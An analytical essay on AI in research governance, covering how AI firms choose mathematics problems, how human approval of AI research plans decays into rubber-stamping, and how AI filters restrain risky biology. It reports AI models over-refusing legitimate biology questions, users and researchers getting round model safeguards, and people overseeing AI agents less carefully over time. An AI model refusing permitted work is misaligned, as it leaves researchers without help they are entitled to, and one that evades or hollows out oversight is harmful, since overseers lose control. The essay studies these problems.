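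DeepMind's selection of Erdős problems fits this warning. But the Declaration doesn't estimate how far research has already shifted, and experts can also care about problems that suit AI. OpenAI said that the ten problems in its August announcement had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Henry Yuen, a theoretical computer scientist, had spent years on one of them. In comments that appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Yuen wrote of several of the ten, "I deeply care about the answers to these questions."

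Gowers and Yuen were judging particular results, not replying to the Declaration. Their comments show that companies have solved significant problems, but not whether companies will keep choosing such problems once the famous ones are solved.

### Who chose the 4,000 problems?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which made progress on 372 problems from most areas of mathematics. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made publishable progress on roughly 9%. Nearly every paper came from a single instruction to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

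Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. They judge at least three of the results to be of the highest theoretical interest. Ninety of the problems appear on a list of what AI ranked as the 500 most important open problems in mathematics.

Constantin's article doesn't identify who chose the 4,000 problems on the October list or by what standard. OpenAI did give a rule for its August results, that a problem should have seen no progress for a decade. Without knowing how the October list was chosen, outsiders can't tell which kinds of problem OpenAI left out, or whether it favoured problems that would make its model look good. A week earlier, a group of mathematicians that advises AI companies had asked them to stop testing hard problems on private models and to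 publish the instructions, time and cost behind each result. OpenAI published the instructions for only ten results.

The standard for choosing problems may have mattered less than it would have for a human team. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of computing at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, trying all 4,000 problems would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million. A mathematician has only a few decades to work and must choose among the problems, but a company with that much money can try them all. The model's abilities, rather than anyone's view of what matters, then determine which questions get answered first.

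People set the agenda in one sense. Mathematicians had posed these problems, many of them long ago, and AI did not decide that they were worth solving. But setting an agenda also includes choosing what to work on now, and OpenAI, which owned the model used on the problems, made that choice without involving the mathematicians who had posed them.

OpenAI's ten August results came partly from trying the right problems, not only from having the best model. After OpenAI announced them, the mathematician Levent Alpöge gave the same problems to Fable, a model from its rival Anthropic, and Fable solved five within a day. Mowshowitz concludes that existing models could already have solved some of these problems if somebody had thought to ask.

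AI can also help compile the list. dlscience describes OpenConjecture, a growing collection of conjectures from recent mathematics papers. A language model rates how well each conjecture is specified, and it often marked conjectures down for slightly ambiguous notation. Anyone who used these ratings to choose problems would favour neatly stated ones over important ones that nobody has yet stated precisely.

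OpenAI's release may influence the next set of questions more than the current one. According to Constantin, the company will fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on results produced by AI. Mathematicians who spend a year understanding those results will have less time for other subjects, and their next questions will probably come from what they have read. The supply of old, clearly stated problems will also shrink as AI solves them. Someone will then have to write new ones, and companies that need problems to train their models have a reason to do it themselves.

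## Can human approval of AI research plans remain real?

OpenAI chose its 4,000 problems without asking the mathematicians who had posed them. Many plans for AI in science would give people more say by having AI propose research and an accountable person approve or reject it. But people can keep the power to reject proposals and stop using it. Under nominal direction, people formally approve the research agenda, but their approval no longer changes it. A committee could reach this state without deciding to, and its minutes would look much the same as before.

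A panel can influence research without rejecting any proposals. If an AI knows that a charity's trustees care most about carers, it may propose mostly research on carers, and the trustees will approve nearly all of it. They still direct the research, because different trustees would have received different proposals. If the agenda would be the same whoever sat on the panel, the panel directs it in name only.

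### Seventy-two seconds for each proposal

Suppose a funding panel has 80 hours a month to read proposals. With 40 proposals, it can spend two hours on each. If AI raises the number to 4,000, each gets 72 seconds, about long enough to read an abstract. Spending two hours on each would then take 100 such panels.

Numbers like these are plausible because AI makes hypotheses so cheap to produce. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the cost of producing one more hypothesis to approach zero, while testing it in a laboratory or clinic stays expensive. Somebody then has to choose the few worth testing. Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes an economics paper that calls the scarce resource "human verification bandwidth".

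The panel could instead read only the 40 plans that an AI ranked highest out of the 4,000. It would again have two hours for each plan, but if it funded ten, the AI would have made 3,960 of the 3,990 rejections.

A ranking can also influence how people judge the proposals they do read, because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which is called anchoring. Heidari and Mohseni advise researchers to interpret their results before asking AI to interpret them, and cite a study of radiologists who read mammograms with AI suggestions. A reviewer who starts with the AI's first choice may likewise look for faults in it without asking what else the panel could fund.

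### Checking a machine that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. In a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, some people had an automated aid that warned them of problems. They missed 41% of the problems the aid failed to flag, while people without an aid missed 3%, according to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026).

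Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and can ask permission before each command. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to use it and, once in each session, replaced a routine request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the requests with that check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose by approving.

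People may also check less over months of use. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Between the earliest and latest tenths, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and reviewers wrote 22% fewer comments. They did not become more lenient towards human programmers, whose approval rate fell in the same projects. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found a similar rise for AI code but no clear trend for human code.

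Yu and colleagues could not measure whether the AI's code had improved, which would have made approving more of it reasonable. They suspect habit because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. Still, 28% of reviewers became less approving, so the drift toward approval is not inevitable.

Experienced users of Claude Code also let it run without approving each action more often. New users do so about 20% of the time, and people with at least 750 sessions do so more than 40% of the time, according to jc-aiwiki, a set of notes on an Anthropic study. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be watching for trouble instead of checking every step. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of the study, adds that some of the rise in automatic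 approval may come from people changing the default settings to suit themselves.

Even a careful reader may lack the knowledge to object. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people to step in when something goes wrong, but takes away the practice they need to do so. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people who used AI while learning a new programming library later understood it less well and were worse at finding errors, without saving much time. A panel whose members had never designed a study without AI might approve its proposals because they couldn't think of anything better.

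Governments rely on human approval anyway. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict only decisions made "solely" by software, so an agency might escape the restriction by having somebody sign off. Green found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies still make faulty algorithms look acceptable. Part of the problem is that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule, Green told the Financial Times (reported by the Ford School, 2025). Keeping a person in the loop is nevertheless becoming the default safeguard in US policy, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026).

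### How much of this applies to research agendas?

These studies looked at pilots, programmers and civil servants, and there is no direct evidence of what happens when funding panels approve AI's research questions month after month. A panel that meets monthly should tire less than someone answering 50 requests in a session, and its members may care a great deal about the subject. But a well-designed study of a question nobody needs answered is harder to recognise as a mistake than a command that deletes a database. A panel may also never learn that it passed over a promising question, whereas programmers often find out about bad code when it fails.

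Data on human oversight are scarce even for research on AI itself, where AI already does much of the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing data may not show whether people's ability to oversee this research is keeping pace with it, and proposes ways to measure this.

Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found that AI was automating some parts of AI research but that people remained involved. Decrypt reported that month that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

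These statements show that people take part, but not how much difference they make. Someone who tells an agent to carry on and someone who redesigns its experiment might both count as steering. Google's figure concerns code, not the choice of questions. Leonel, Du and Eyal (2026) make a similar distinction for laboratories in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*. They write that keeping people present is only part of the problem, because people also have to stay meaningfully engaged with systems that are increasingly hard to understand.

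### Rivals who approve faster

Careful review takes time, and a competitor may skip it. Suppose an AI can design, run and analyse a computer experiment in a day. A laboratory whose committee approves one experiment a month completes 12 experiments a year, while one that lets the AI continue without approval could complete 365. Both laboratories might prefer careful review, but either would fall behind if it were the only one doing it.

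Companies already have a reason to seek human approval less often. Anthropic reports that business users who replaced manual approval with its automated check submit about 25% more code changes, though the most productive people may have switched first. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses the check for research agents that work overnight to improve test scores and hand over finished changes in the morning.

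Google released four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks to 18 November. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He also said people would keep overseeing the process (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026). A company could keep that promise while giving people less and less time for each decision.

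### Why a high approval rate proves nothing

Suppose two panels each receive 100 proposals and approve 95. The first received five bad proposals and rejected all of them. The second received 40 bad proposals and rejected only five of them, or one in eight. Their approval rates are identical, even though the first panel was much better at catching bad proposals.

The same applies to Claude Code's users, who approve 97% of its requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that anybody was careless. The planted commands are much better evidence of carelessness.

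A funder could plant weak proposals in the same way. Some should contain a mistake, such as a trial too small to detect the effect under study. Others should be competent studies of questions that the panel's own priorities rule out, because people who notice bad statistics may still approve a pointless question. The funder also has to count the sound proposals the panel rejects, or a panel could pass by rejecting everything. This would test whether members are paying attention, but not whether they can recognise the best ideas. Expert reviewers did poorly at that in Si and colleagues' experiment.

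To test for anchoring, the funder could hide the AI's ranking until each member has written down which questions they would fund and why. Members who then switch to the AI's choices should be able to say what changed their minds. The funder could also show half the members the real ranking and the other half a shuffled one. If both halves mostly approve the questions at the top of their list, a question's position affects their decisions more than its content does.

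The most direct test for nominal direction is whether different reviewers would change the agenda. A funder could give the same 4,000 proposals and the same AI ranking to a panel of carers and a panel of neurologists, and ask each to choose 40. Two panels choosing at random would share 0.4 proposals on average, and two panels that followed the ranking would share all 40. If the carers and neurologists agreed on 38, the ranking probably decided the outcome. They might have agreed without it, though, so another pair of panels should choose from a smaller pool with no ranking, to show how much such people normally agree. Each panel should also be able to tell the AI its priorities before the AI writes any proposals, since the panel may have the most influence at that stage.

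### Which remedies would help?

Heidari and Mohseni want a named researcher to be accountable for each question, with reasons for adopting it and the power to refuse it. Colleagues can find out whether that person can defend a hypothesis that an AI had ranked first, even though they can't see whether the person truly chose it. Researchers already face this test in grant panels, job talks and replies to reviewers.

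The rule gives somebody a reason to think before signing. But one person could sign for 200 questions, and an AI could write the reasons. The rule therefore needs to limit how many questions each person answers for, and colleagues should question them without AI to help. Researchers also need to be able to refuse, and someone whose employer counts finished projects and who has no money for an alternative will rarely do so. Green's work also suggests that an institution could blame the named person for an agenda that nobody had time to review properly.

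Capping the number of proposals would give reviewers more time for each one. Heidari and Mohseni argue that preserving human peer review will require limits on how many papers each author may submit, and a funder could limit proposals in the same way. But someone would still have to cut 4,000 ideas to 40, and if an AI does that, the panel only gains time to study the AI's choices.

The panel could spend 40 hours, half the month's total, reading 20 randomly chosen proposals that the AI rejected. If the panel would have preferred 5% of the rejected proposals to something on the shortlist, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one. A cap would do little harm in medicine, where nobody could run 4,000 trials anyway. In mathematics, where a company can afford to have AI try 4,000 problems, a cap would delay answers even though there is little need to choose among the problems.

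People could also choose goals instead of approving individual projects. A panel with 80 hours could spend 20 hours on each of four goals. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of single requests. They may think harder about plans, or the plans may more often be wrong. Anthropic planted dangerous commands but no bad plans, so we can't tell from its experiment which explanation is right.

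A goal gives people control only if it rules something out, and the first priority on the children's cancer list ruled out very little. An AI told to "find better treatments for dementia" would decide nearly everything itself, but it would have much less room if told to "find out what would let carers sleep through the night." The panel would still have to read a sample of the resulting projects, because instructions to an AI research system can have effects their writer didn't expect.

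An automated check like Anthropic's, which blocked many dangerous commands, could remove unsafe or unworkable research proposals. Screening out questions that aren't worth asking would be harder, because developers can describe what makes a command dangerous but have no comparable standard for a question's worth.

Green proposes that institutions show that human oversight works before relying on it, and submit the evidence to democratic review. A research funder could publish how well its panels performed on planted proposals before letting AI draft more of the agenda. This may be the most useful remedy because it would show whether the others were working.

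### Losing influence a little at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society without any AI seizing power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and cooperate. As AI replaces more of these contributions, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and competition rewards the institutions that hand over the most to AI. Each step can look sensible by itself, but the eventual loss of influence could be an existential catastrophe.

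Applied to science, the argument suggests that scientists can influence research without sitting on any panel. Because they are reluctant to leave their usual work, they can slow down a funder's bad plans as well as good ones. A funder whose research was done by AI agents would not have to persuade scientists, so the formal power to reject a proposal would matter much more than it does now.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. People might interrupt that progress if they noticed what was happening, but a panel with a 95% approval rate could easily believe it was in charge.

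Another reply is that people have long directed experts whose work they did not understand. Kennedy and Congress did not need to understand orbital mechanics to send astronauts to the Moon. The philosopher Ortmann argues that relying on AI requires only that somebody has established its reliability. Heidari and Mohseni reject this view because they think science should also give people understanding.

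The reply shows that a panel needn't follow every technical detail. But Kennedy's advisers could question engineers who disagreed with one another and had reputations to lose, and everyone could see whether the landing had worked. Asking a second AI gives less protection if different companies' models tend to make the same mistakes. Most research agendas also have no result as easy to check as a Moon landing. People who can't follow the research can still direct it if they set goals whose failure they could see, have independent experts to consult, and can fund other work. A dementia charity that rejected all of an AI's proposals, for example, would need scientists who could still write their own.

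## Can a society forbid a line of research that AI could pursue?

When a funding panel rejects a proposal, it usually just wants to spend the money on something else, and another funder may take up the idea. But setting a research agenda sometimes also means trying to ensure that nobody pursues an idea. This is harder than starting a line of research, which takes only one funder, because nearly everybody has to hold back.

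### Should any question be off limits?

Even defenders of free inquiry accept limits on methods, such as the rule against experimenting on people without their consent, but they are much less willing to rule out a question. In *Unacceptable Images*, the opening chapter of his 2001 book, Kitcher imagines a study showing that anyone could cook ordinary groceries into a bomb far more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. He writes that these defenders might agree that nobody should do that study, but would call it a rare exception.

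Later in the book Kitcher considers a case that scientists really face, which is research into whether women, or members of an ethnic minority, are naturally less suited to some sought-after role. He argues that scientists should not do this research if three things are true:

- *The effects are lopsided.* If people think the evidence supports the claim, old prejudices revive and the group loses public help and self-respect. If the evidence goes the other way, the group's situation hardly improves.
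- *The evidence will probably be unclear.* The best methods would leave the claim about 50% likely to be true.
- *People will misread it.* Because of existing prejudice, they will treat a 50% chance as near certainty.

Suppose a study tests a claim about a disadvantaged group. There is an 80% chance that the study is inconclusive but people take it as proof, which lowers the group's well-being by 10 units. There is a 20% chance that it clearly refutes the claim, which raises the group's well-being by 1 unit. The expected change in the group's well-being is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 10, or −7.8 units, and researchers will probably have learned very little. Kitcher concludes that nobody has a right to free inquiry when it would unfairly add to the burdens of people who are already worse off.

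One objection is that Aristotelians could have used this argument against Galileo, and devout Victorians against Darwin. Kitcher replies that almost everyone in those societies was biased against the new theories, so people were unlikely to accept them too easily. By contrast, a modern scientist who claims that one race is less intelligent may defy colleagues, but many other people already half believe the claim.

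Critics also dispute the premises, and *Contemporary Nativism, Scientific Texture, and the Moral Limits of Free Inquiry* (2022) finds some of the main ones unconvincing. *Two Millian Arguments* draws on Helen Longino's view that scientists can overcome bias by criticising one another's hypotheses and the assumptions behind them. That may work within a field, but the public often hears the original claim without the criticism. *Should Some Knowledge Be Forbidden?* (2022) points out that scientists have documented that publishing such claims harms women and Black people.

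A more general defence of free inquiry is that discoveries are unpredictable, so a ban could block something useful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom toxins. Such unpredictability is a good reason to be slow to forbid research. But harm can be as unexpected as benefit, so uncertainty alone doesn't favour going ahead. Uncertainty also matters less when a project's intended result is known, as when a team sets out to make a virus more transmissible.

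### Why Kitcher opposes bans

Kitcher thinks some research is wrong, but he doesn't want governments to ban it. If nobody were allowed to study racial differences in intelligence, people could easily conclude that everyone already knows what the research would find. A ban would also let prejudiced people pose as persecuted truth-seekers like Galileo, and he expects that withdrawing public money would have much the same effect. He doesn't trust scientists' consciences to prevent the research either, because those who want to do it are the least likely to accept that the evidence is biased.

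A vote might not protect the group either. In Issues in Science and Technology, Dale Jamieson saw nothing in Kitcher's democratic ideal, well-ordered science, to stop people from approving research that benefited everyone except the worst-off, who would lose a little.

Kitcher's objection to bans is strongest when the answer to a question would lower a group's standing. It is much weaker against a ban on making a dangerous virus, since few people would take that ban as proof that the government was hiding an uncomfortable truth. Most real restraints, like a virus ban, have stopped people from making or releasing something.

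### Six attempts to hold research back

| Restraint | Who decided | What it covered | How it worked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | Leading biologists | Some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms | Voluntary agreement, followed by conditions on federal grants | Most work resumed under safety rules, which officials later relaxed |
| Human cloning, from 1997 | National governments | Cloned babies and, in some countries, cloned embryos for research | Criminal law in many countries; in the US, limits on federal money but no federal ban | Limits remain |
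| Heritable gene editing | National governments | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Criminal law, medical licensing and, in the US, a bar on regulators considering applications | A scientist in China broke the rules in 2018; most limits remain |
| Risky virus research, 2014–17 and from 2025 | The White House | Experiments that could make certain viruses more dangerous | Federal funding | Case-by-case review replaced the first pause; a 2025 order began another |
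| SCoPEx, 2021–24 | Harvard University and its partners, under public pressure | A balloon experiment on reflecting sunlight to cool the planet | Loss of a launch site and support | Harvard cancelled it |
| Mirror life, from 2024 | Scientists, so far | Organisms built from mirror-image molecules | Voluntary restraint | Campaigners are seeking firmer rules |

The recombinant DNA pause ended at the Asilomar conference in California in February 1975. The pause worked partly because few laboratories could do the experiments and many of their leaders knew one another. The scientists who called for it were also asking colleagues only to wait until they understood the risks better. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause, although the consequences concerned everyone.

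Laws have deterred most scientists from starting pregnancies with edited embryos, but they did not stop He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. He needed embryos, willing parents and medical staff, so other people had several chances to stop him.

Limits on public funding don't cover privately funded research. The May 2025 order suspended federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities, until officials had written a stricter policy. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The order also asked for a plan to govern privately funded work. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, still found gaps in the federal rules on risky research in September 2026.

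People can stop an experiment without a ban, as they did with SCoPEx, Harvard's solar geoengineering project. In 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in northern Europe, objected to a test flight from Sweden that would only have tested equipment. The Swedish Space Corporation canceled the flight, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. Research continued elsewhere, and in 2025 the British government's research agency ARIA announced funding for small outdoor experiments.

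### The campaign against mirror life

Many of life's molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and living things mostly use only one of the two. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to build such organisms, asked their colleagues not to create mirror bacteria unless there was good evidence that it would be safe. They feared that immune systems and natural predators might not stop the bacteria.

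Nobody has made mirror life, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) says scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned that the ability to make it was growing and that falling costs could let more people try, BBC Science Focus reported. The board considers the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high", according to UNU. Regulators could therefore allow research on the molecules and forbid attempts to make the organisms, but the research on molecules could also help scientists make a whole organism.

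Restraint still depends mostly on scientists' goodwill. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that a statement from a 2025 conference on the future of biotechnology opposed creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. Britain's national research funder, however, had only added mirror life to its guidance on research that might be misused. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes starting with voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, along with an international code of conduct, which could prepare the way for regulation.

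Now is probably a good time to agree on limits, because no company yet depends on making mirror organisms and no patient would lose an existing treatment.

### What AI changes

All these restraints worked through people, money, laboratories or materials. A colleague could refuse to help, a funder could refuse to pay, and a launch site could cancel a flight. Most of these restraints don't apply to a question that AI can answer by computation alone.

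Someone trying to build a mirror bacterium would still need a laboratory, specialised materials and a long series of experiments, even if AI planned every step, so suppliers, funders and inspectors could still intervene. But someone looking for differences in test scores between ethnic groups might need only an existing dataset and an AI agent, which could write the paper the same day without any colleague agreeing to help. The dataset's owners could refuse access only if the data were not already public. AI therefore weakens restraint most for the kind of research that worried Kitcher.

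Computing costs are also becoming less of a barrier. In an earlier protein-design project, Anthropic let Claude spend up to $10,000 on computing for each target. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude has since made more than 30 biology models run about four times faster on average. If the whole cost fell in proportion, work that cost $10,000 would cost $2,500. Anthropic is releasing the improved code to everyone, which will help people design medicines but could also help people do work that a government wants to prevent.

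In 1974 biologists could pause a line of research by declining to do it themselves. If AI agents can do the work, a pause also requires the companies that develop and run those agents to refuse.

### Who can refuse now?

Cloud companies can deny researchers computing power, and governments can restrict exports of chips and models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that in June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two of the company's models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on one of them. The concern was cybersecurity, but withdrawing a model also takes it away from researchers in other fields, such as cancer research.

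Journals can refuse to publish. In 2011 a US advisory board asked two journals to leave details out of bird flu studies, then a few months later supported publishing revised versions. But by the time a journal decides, somebody already has the answer and can usually post it online.

AI developers can intervene earlier, when a user asks the question. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions. The filter is a smaller AI system that checks each request and sends those it classifies as risky to a less capable model. In August Anthropic reported that new rules for the filter had cut these interventions by about 85% in its tests. But the filter still blocked questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and the company said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

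OpenAI gives approved organisations more freedom. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a specialised biology model in April, and eligible organisations anywhere have been able to use it since September. The company reviews each application and assigns one of two levels of access, according to *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which covers OpenAI's general models, asks applicants to describe their organisation and what they plan to do. A private company therefore reads research plans and decides how much help each one gets, much as a funder does.

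Developers can also close accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of biological misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The users had evaded regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research, according to McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic shut the research down even though it could not tell whether it was legitimate. Gounder points out that the company acted voluntarily, with no legal safeguards to back it up.

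### Blocking legitimate research

Most of the requests a filter blocks will be legitimate, because dangerous users are rare. Suppose 10 of every million biology requests come from someone planning a weapon, and a filter catches 99% of those but also blocks 1% of the rest. For every million requests, it will stop about 10 dangerous ones and 10,000 legitimate ones. That might still be worth it if one of the 10 could lead to a pandemic, but the researchers behind the 10,000 would have good reason to complain.

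NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* found in interviews that AI safeguards often restrict beneficial work. The bioengineer Patrick Boyle called his daily experience of the leading models "one of frustration", according to LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a user of OpenAI's forum argues that the restrictions are especially hard on scientists in countries such as Brazil, who already have less access to equipment and software and could benefit most from AI.

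The rules are also unpredictable. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks models' responses to 542 biology prompts. One Anthropic model answered about 37% of the harmless prompts in October and 57% in early November. A scientist who planned a project around that model could not have known which questions it would answer a month later.

Researchers who are refused by one AI model can often ask another. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a molecular biologist who asked several models about a method for preparing patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models, which anyone can download, all answered. The biologist scored the best open-weight answers at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%. This was only one question, but it shows how a refusal can inconvenience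 an honest scientist without keeping the answer from anyone else.

### Should companies make these rules?

Companies that restrict biology research may also have a commercial interest in it. Anthropic has set up its own biology laboratory, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026), and NTI reports that it bought a drug-discovery start-up. If Anthropic's own scientists could use a model without the filter, they would have an advantage over outside scientists, even if the company had introduced the filter purely for safety. Neither report suggests that Anthropic has used its rules to hold back competitors.

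Anthropic replies that Fable 5 could give someone planning a biological weapon abilities they could not find elsewhere, and that such people know how to make dangerous work look ordinary. Starting with a very broad filter also let everyone else use the model weeks or months sooner. The company has introduced a verification programme that gives life scientists looser safeguards on some models. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits that standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work, and offers selected institutions less restricted access.

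These are good reasons for somebody to refuse some requests, and a company that runs a powerful model can't wait for a legislature to write perfect rules. But they are weaker reasons for letting the company decide alone. Kennedy's complaint about Asilomar also applies here, though the scientists at Asilomar were at least restricting their own work.

Company rules also face commercial pressure. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the founder of one AI company said customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. That gives Anthropic a reason to fix mistakes, but it could also push companies to loosen restrictions that ought to stay.

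A legislature has to change its limits on research in public. British law forbids scientists from growing human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. An independent ethics body has recommended raising the limit to 30 days, according to Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*. People on both sides can argue about the number before it changes, but few outsiders have a comparable chance to argue about an AI system's filter.

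Public bodies could decide what the filters should block, while AI companies kept running them. SecureBio already sorts its prompts into three groups: a narrow set of the most dangerous topics, which it thinks developers should restrict; risky topics that it thinks should be open to verified researchers; and biology that it thinks should be open to everyone. A government could consult the public on which topics belong in each group, require companies to report how often they block harmless questions, and let researchers appeal to someone outside the company. Verification would also have to be open to scientists at small or foreign institutions, or the rules would favour laboratories that already have the most resources.

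Such a system could slow down dangerous biology, especially if governments also controlled the materials and laboratories it needs. It would do much less to prevent the research that worried Kitcher, because someone could do it with a downloaded model. And if the leading companies' models all refused, some people would take the refusals as proof that the companies were hiding the answer.
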